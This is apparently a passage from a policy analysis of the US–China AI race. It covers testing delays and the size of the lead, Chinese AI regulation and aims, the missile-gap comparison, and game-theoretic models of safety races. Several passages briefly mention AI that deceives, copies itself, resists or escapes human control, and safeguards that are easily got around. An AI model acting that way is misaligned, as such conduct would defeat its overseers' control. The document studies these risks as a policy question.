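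A rule could also delay training by making a company pass a safety check before it starts or continues a training run, or by limiting how fast capabilities may grow. Neither state law does this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies in democracies agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He adds that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Such limits would still slow development itself, however.

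### A worked illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is seven months and both countries improve at the same steady pace. An American company finishes new models in January, May and September, and a rule requires a one-month test before each release. The models come out in February, June and October, each one month late. The delays don't accumulate, because the company works on the next model during testing. A Chinese company that used to match each model seven months after its release now matches it after six months, and the gap doesn't shrink further.

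Now suppose the company waits until each test ends before starting on the next model. Its four-month cycle becomes five months, so it runs at 80% of its former pace. The Chinese company catches up by 0.2 months every month, and the seven-month lead is gone after 7 / 0.2 = 35 months. If the Chinese company also slows, to 90%, it catches up by 0.1 months every month, and the lead lasts 7 / 0.1 = 70 months. If the Chinese company slows to 80% as well, the lead never shrinks.

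| Lead at the start | Lead with a one-month test before each release | Leader at 80%, follower at 100%: lead gone after | Leader at 80%, follower at 90%: lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 35 months | 70 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 60 months | 120 months |

The top row uses the lowest estimate for Kimi K3, and the bottom row uses the low end of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. A month of testing uses up most of a six-week lead.

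By the same arithmetic, a leader that slows down for safety can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, unless the follower slows too. With a seven-month lead, it could run at 80% for 35 months and do 28 months of work, which leaves seven extra months for safety research and testing. Stopping completely for seven months would give it the same amount of time. In the 70-month case the follower does slow, and the leader gains 14 months.

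Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If a country with a seven-month lead slowed down by that much on its own, it would end up five to seventeen months behind. He says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but on these numbers that is true only if Chinese developers also lose time or the lead first becomes much larger.

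A smaller slowdown would not use up the whole lead. If the dangerous period is two years away, a leader moving at 80% of full speed loses 4.8 months of its lead by then and is still about two months ahead.

### Why a follower may slow when the leader does

The 90% case is plausible because followers get part of their progress from the leader. Nobody has measured how much, but if it is half, a leader that slows to 80% of its normal pace would slow its followers to 90% of theirs (half of 100% plus half of 80%).

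Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind them. One way is to reproduce a method after seeing that it works, as DeepSeek did with o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing.

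Followers can also put large numbers of questions to the leader's model and train their own model on the answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch thinks this may let a company reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less computing power. It calls the evidence patchy, though, and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Distillation works less well for small models, and a follower still has to do much of the trial-and-error training that teaches a model to reason.

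A month of testing before release takes a month off the visible lead, but it also makes Chinese companies wait a month longer to train on the model's outputs. If distillation matters this much, that wait partly offsets the lost lead, though nobody knows by how much.

The events of autumn 2026 fit this account only in part. Chinese flagship releases hit a lull after American companies tightened their defences against distillation, as one would expect if Chinese companies depended on it, though a shortage of chips could also explain the lull. Moonshot then improved its model despite the tighter defences. 佘 takes this as proof that Chinese progress doesn't rest on distillation alone, and Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own changes in model design.

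A follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's past work to copy, so if the leader slows down today, the follower may not slow down until it gets closer. If so, the lead would shrink at first about as fast as in the 35-month case, and more slowly towards the end.

### Theft and self-improving research

The arithmetic holds only if the follower has to train its own models. A model's weights are a file, and a spy who copies it gets the finished model without the months of research and the computing power that went into it. If China stole the best American model, the lead in available models would fall from seven months to zero in a day, a bigger loss than any testing rule could cause. The United States would still have its chips, its researchers and whatever it was building next, so it would regain some of the lead with its next model, unless that was stolen too.

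The arithmetic also fails if AI speeds up AI research, because progress no longer has a steady pace. If both countries speed up in the same way as they reach each level of capability, the follower repeats the leader's path seven months later. The lead is still seven months, but capability grows more in each of those months. If capability doubles every seven months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as capable, and a one-month delay in development leaves it half as capable as it would otherwise have been.

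In practice the lead would probably grow in months too. The company with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers, and Epoch expects this to widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same. In April 2026 it judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

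In such a period, the difference between delaying release and delaying development becomes much larger. A company that waits a month to sell a model can still get its full benefit for research, while one that has to stop using it internally loses a month of the fastest progress it has ever made. But Amodei sees the danger in that internal use. He writes that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A test that applied only to release would come too late to prevent this.

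## What China is aiming at and how it regulates AI

The length of the American lead matters most if China is pursuing the same goal. The Chinese government seems mainly to want AI used across its economy. But several leading Chinese companies want to build AGI, and by late 2026 some were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Unlike the United States, China has rules that companies must satisfy before they open a chatbot to the public. These rules mostly cover content and do much less to address hacking, weapons or loss of control.

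### A government that wants AI in use

China's most comprehensive national AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent priorities are economic growth and an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a threshold to cross first.

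Chinese regulators also treat technical standards as a way to spread AI. In November 2026 they told reporters that China had led work on 78 international AI standards, including 49 for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

Public documents are weak evidence of private plans, since a government with a secret AGI programme could publish the same ones. How the government uses its computing power is better evidence, because large data centres are hard to hide. A state-led AGI project would need centralised computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralise it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they also saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. They report that most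 of China's influential policy advisers think current methods are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

China may focus on spreading AI by choice, or because it has few advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that this approach suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data but few such chips. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's aims could change if its supply does.

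### Companies and officials who want more

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said AGI is a goal. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. These companies have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, which would be a reason not to spend everything on data centres.

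The companies' ambitions had grown by November 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, "a very plain idea". The military case for racing depends on this feedback loop. Rapley judged in September that such a breakthrough did not look imminent in China, and he may still be right, since a company can want it without being close. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

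The best evidence that Chinese officials see themselves in a rivalry concerns technology in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping's order, at a leadership study session in October 2018, to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". DeepSeek's success in early 2025 then brought high-level meetings and new investment. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the resulting dispute over whether China is racing to AGI as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic can point out that much of the excitement went into adding DeepSeek to existing products, from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

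In July 2026, Xi committed to open source in his largest speech on AI so far. A government hoping to monopolise superintelligence would be unlikely to want its companies to give away their best models. But the commitment might not last. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether this was just another conference speech, and discusses full nationalisation as one possible future.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

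Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote him accepting that AI may at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely, but he considers it a fiction that China is racing to reach that point.

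The claim has sometimes run well ahead of the evidence. In 2017, Transformer recounts, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. (The *Transformer* article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two shouldn't count as independent witnesses.)

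Critics of this view can fairly point to its track record. The post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects failed predictions, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States on AGI. Kimi K3 and its predecessors have disproved the claim about resources, and people who misjudged China's capabilities may also be wrong about its aims. However, the post also notes that Chinese AI turned out to be open when many had expected a secret crash programme, which counts in Ó hÉigeartaigh's favour.

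A harder problem for him is that China's intentions may not matter much. If AGI grows out of the same models that run customer service and write code, a country that only wants excellent tools will still end up near the frontier, and could then decide to race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society calls the competition real but questions whether it is a decisive race to AGI. "Fiction" still seems about right for the claim that Beijing is running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, but it is too strong for the claim that Chinese companies want AGI.

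### The rules in force

China's main rule for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public in mainland China generative AI that could influence public opinion. In practice, a company tests its model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, and officials then question the model themselves. Hundreds of services have gone through this process.

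A technical document of February 2024, since turned into a national standard, sets out the tests:

- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
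- A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those drawn. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and 15 failures to refuse out of 300. The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state or split the country, along with terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, business misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, or about a model that resists control. The document tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make malware and weapons,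 but it sets no test for these risks.

The Chinese test measures how a model answers a fixed set of questions, so a company can pass it without making the model hard to trick. This probably helps explain why CAISI found a DeepSeek model's safeguards so easy to get around.

The filing duty also doesn't apply before a public launch, so a company can train a model and use it in its own research without filing. Chinese regulators, like American ones, can therefore miss AI that speeds up AI research inside a company. It is unclear whether the duty covers a developer that only posts weights for others to download.

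Since September 2025, a separate rule has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others go into the file's metadata, which platforms must check. The labels help against deepfakes and fraud but don't limit what a model can do.

China addresses the most serious AI dangers in its national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee under the internet regulator published in 2024 and expanded in September 2025. The expanded version covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is only guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's head Brian Tse, presents such documents as proof that China takes catastrophic risk seriously. They show that officials have thought about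 the risk, but not that anyone has delayed a Chinese model because of it.

The content rules, on the other hand, have delayed products, including Baidu's chatbot, so Beijing doesn't put speed above everything else. It is willing to slow its companies down for the risks it cares about most, which so far have been mainly political.

### A law in preparation and a warning in *Qiushi*

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of China's economic planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system misses. But Wang gave no date in the remarks Caixin reported, and China still has no unified AI law more than three years after the State Council started work on one.

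On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion". The essay argued that AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds some reasons for caution: readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, some Chinese readers understand the key term as a looser "intelligence burst", and the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

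The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. But Rapley summed up Beijing's attitude that month as being that Americans are welcome to slow down their own AI if they fear it will escape their control, but China won't slow its progress on their account.

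### How race talk is received in Beijing

Chinese officials publicly treat American talk of a race as both a threat and an excuse. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. Chen (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the party-run Global Times, so they show what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Still, the complaint makes sense, because a slowdown that keeps China behind looks a lot like containment to China.

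Some Chinese scholars don't share the American goal. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao responded in a Chinese policy journal by asking why heavy American spending on AI had done so little for productivity outside the technology sector.

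American talk of an AI race with China could help start one. When American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders can't be sure that this is only rhetoric. They might respond by putting more money and computing power into AGI, and Chinese officials who want stricter rules might lose arguments at home. Americans would then see a Chinese crash programme and conclude that China had been racing all along. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race in this way. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that this would make it harder for the United States to win than if China weren't racing.

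The direct evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one remark at one meeting. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Sixteen months later, after a great deal more race talk, the Chinese government was speeding up its AI law and the party's theory journal was warning about human extinction. The American rhetoric may have slowed the spread of caution, but it clearly didn't stop it.

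China has probably reacted more to US actions than to the statements of American politicians. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that the party's 2024 reform programme aimed, among other things, to overcome technological "chokepoints". American chip controls are the most obvious chokepoint in AI.

### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a rival's progress in this way before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence agencies then had very little evidence from which to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would soon have.

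| When | American estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | Could reach 100 about a year after the first ones entered service, and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The actual number in 1961 was about four, so the 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for the highest figures. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about China comes from technology companies that know more than the public and gain from competitive policies.

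In November 1957 a presidential panel, the Gaither committee, recommended that the United States raise its planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still expanded the missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

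The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness. It then built intercontinental missiles until it had more than the United States, around 1970. The huge Soviet force that Americans had feared in 1957 did appear, about a decade late, and the American build-up was one of the reasons.

The comparison with the missile gap fails in an important way because Americans can test Chinese models. Soviet missiles were behind closed borders, and the United States needed almost four years and the first spy satellites to correct its estimates. CAISI can assess a new Chinese model within weeks, and anyone can download many of the leading ones, so a 35-fold error would be unlikely to last. The tests also show that China is close behind, whereas the United States had far more missiles than the Soviet Union.

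But testers can't examine a model that a company keeps private, and testing can't show what China intends to do. The 1957 and 1958 estimates mostly described what Soviet factories could build if Moscow chose to, and many Americans took them as forecasts of what the Soviets would build. People who argue that China will gather its chips into a single AGI project because it could are making the same mistake.

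## What models of technology races predict about safety

Since 2013, economists and AI researchers have modeled the race argument as mathematical games. The payoff table discussed earlier gave each country two options, racing or holding back, but most of these games let competitors choose how careful to be. Researchers then work out how that choice changes with the size of the lead, the number of competitors and how much each competitor fears losing. No AI catastrophes have happened, so nobody can fit the models to data on them. The percentages the models produce therefore aren't forecasts, though the models can show the direction of an effect and the reason for it.

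### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model, which takes only a few pages:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so every bit of safety costs an equal bit of performance.
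4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The number *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. The follower stays behind as long as

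*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, overtaking would be worth 0.4 to the follower and staying behind only 0.3, so the follower would cut its safety to 0.4 and win.

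| Leader's safety | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lead of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

The lead here is in units of capability, and there is no way to convert the American lead of roughly seven months into them.

### What a slogan does in this model

With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 60%, and raising it to 1 increases the risk to 80%. The risk rises because each team thinks losing would be worse, even though neither team's capability has changed. "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests that the loser gets nothing, which is close to an enmity of 1. "Better dead than Red" would be an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

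A slogan could also help a country raise money for research and so increase its lead. But safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a slogan that doubles enmity must also double the lead to keep safety the same.

The model gives both teams the same enmity. If they differ, the follower's enmity is what matters in this derivation, because the leader considers only what would tempt the follower to overtake it. American speeches about the horrors of a Chinese victory would then reduce safety mainly by convincing Chinese leaders that an American victory would be ruinous for them. This is less clear-cut if luck affects who wins, because a leader that might lose anyway also has a reason to cut safety when it is more afraid of losing.

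### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, maximum capability μ, enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
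| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than between two.

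The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is too strong. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the numbers, as in the second and third rows. The danger comes from close races when teams know everyone's capability, and from weak teams that assume they are behind when teams know only their own.

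The contest between the United States and China is closer to the open case, apart from the models that companies keep private.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the same game and drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. If one country's score is ahead by *g*, its chance of winning is

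1 / (1 + e^(−*mg*)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score 0.2 higher gives a 50% chance of winning if *m* is 0, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again min(1, Δ/enmity).

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning more than it would in a less decisive race. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, publishing everyone's capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. When capabilities are public, a distant follower can see that it has no hope of winning, but two close rivals can also see that cutting a few corners would decide the race.

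Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race becoming more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project and taking more risks. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity regardless of the physics.

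They also read Khrushchev's missile boasts as an attempt to make Washington give up the race, and think the attempt failed because Moscow offered no proof.

AI has probably become more decisive since these race models were published. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a technology to be highly decisive when it iterates on an existing one, and frontier developers now improve their AI systems largely by iterating. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. That warning now looks mistaken, which weakens their case for openness, since they recommend it mainly for the early and uncertain stages of a technology.

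In their basic game, only the winner can cause the disaster. They also find that if the loser's carelessness can cause it too, both sides take less care, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This second version seems more realistic for AI, because a model in second place can still help someone build a weapon.

### Followers who are close enough to gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a different result by modeling the race over time. In each period, two countries decide whether to deploy the technology or wait until they understand it better. A country that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands well and that is less likely to cause a disaster.

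A follower that is hopelessly behind waits, because even a reckless deployment probably won't win. A follower that has caught up can deploy the version it understands well and still compete. The dangerous case is in between, where the follower has a real chance of winning but only by deploying something it doesn't understand. If enmity is also high, it deploys anyway, and the leader may hurry to finish first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore predicts that closing the gap lowers the risk between bitter rivals but raises it when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak.

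This complicates the argument that a larger American lead would give more time for safety. China looks more like a capable follower than a hopeless one, so a policy that moved it from nearly level to somewhat behind could make it more reckless, while one that moved it from somewhat behind to far behind could make it less so. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it doesn't show where a lead of seven months, or the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, would fall.

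The model also shows how safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both countries always deploy their most powerful version when its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20% the follower can hold back, and above 20% both can be more cautious. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer, but it would lead to so many more attempts that the total risk would rise. Further improvements would lower the total risk again.

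Enmity has no such reversal. In this model it either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

### When rules help and when they harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when developers would be better off if a regulator made them act safely. In their model, unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out their winnings. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy is doing best.

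If the final prize is close and far larger than anything earned along the way, the payoffs are simple. Count the prize as 1 and adjust for how quickly developers reach it:

- Two safe developers get ½ each.
- Two unsafe developers get *v*(1 − *p*)/2 each.
- If a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one gets nothing and the unsafe one gets *v*(1 − *p*).

Universal safety is better for everyone if *v*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only if it has a higher payoff than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. For that, ½ must be larger than *v*(1 − *p*) + *v*(1 − *p*)/2, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If skipping safety measures makes developers 1.5 times as fast (*v* = 1.5), *p* must be above 33% for universal safety to be better for everyone and above 78% for safe behaviour to spread by itself.

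| Chance of a setback | What developers do without rules | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Harms them, because they lose more from delay than they save |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Helps them, because all would be better off acting safely |
| Above 78% | Act safely | Little or none |

The case against early regulation fits the top row, but that row includes only developers' gains and losses. If each setback also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the same calculation would put the lower threshold at 17%, and greater public harm would reduce it further. For a disaster that kills people outside the industry, the range in which rules do harm could be very small.

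Safety also depends on the length of the race. In a simulation with a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers took over when the prize was near, while safe ones did better when it was far off and steady earnings mattered more. A geopolitical deadline implies that the prize is near. Developers who believe this have a reason to cut corners on safety, even if the deadline is wrong. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions in a long race, governments should encourage more risk-taking.

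### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe can slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it can't, however large the catastrophe. In the model, both sides suffer equally whoever causes it, so the danger doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and moving second.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk begins when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but the leader pauses for safety to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

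The main question is whether holding back makes a disaster less likely or only changes who causes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the most capable system in the world, so a leader that pauses reduces the risk, at least until the follower catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, firms that care only about profit slow down only when the risk of disaster is high. If profits grow 50% a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at 40% of the maximum speed of AI development, then keeping to the pace of safety research costs the firms 60% of that growth, or 30 percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms prefer the slower pace only when that risk is above about 26% a year. A disaster costs these firms only their future profits, so a firm or government that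 also counted lives would slow down at a much lower risk. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. A company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the danger by enough. Under a common rule for all three, a cut in cumulative hazard of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company demands 8.3 points:

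- 0.25 because a later payoff is worth less.
- 0.5 because it counts only its own third of the danger it creates.
- 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

In the main scenario, the racing companies finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals still use 35% of their computing power for research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe then falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

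In Gan's model, forcing all three companies to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power lowers the risk only to 54%, because they respond by racing harder. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow the race. This voluntary agreement of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

Gan takes the 75% assumption from someone else's scenario and sets the strength of competition so that companies choose the speed he assumes. His model therefore can't show that competition makes real companies move fast. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the extra danger on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario. The finding that unilateral restraint has a weak effect seems more believable than any particular number, because it follows from rivals mostly carrying on as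 before.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Two papers model countries' restraint directly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds the complication that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to get ahead.

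### How people play the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of Han's game in pairs. Each safe choice moved a player forward one step and each unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

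The experiment did not confirm its main predictions. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The strongest pattern in later, exploratory analysis was that a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90% in comparable situations.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, those who were behind made more unsafe choices, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have longer to think and more to lose.

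### What happens without the shared assumptions

Nearly all these models assume that safety slows development. If it didn't, followers would gain nothing by skimping on safety, and most of the results would disappear. *Racing to the Precipice* is easy to adapt to a partial trade-off. If each unit of safety reduces performance by only *k* units, the leader's safety becomes min(1, Δ/(*ke*)), so halving *k* has the same effect on it as doubling the lead. *k* is low for testing that delays a release while the company continues its research, and high for a pause in training.

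The assumption that one side wins matters about as much. When Gan halves the prize's share of the industry's value and changes nothing else, the companies cut research from 50% of their computing power to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If AI turns out like most industries, with several profitable firms and no permanent winner, the pressure to cut corners is much weaker. Enmity still has a milder effect, because people who think losing would be terrible will give up some safety to avoid it.

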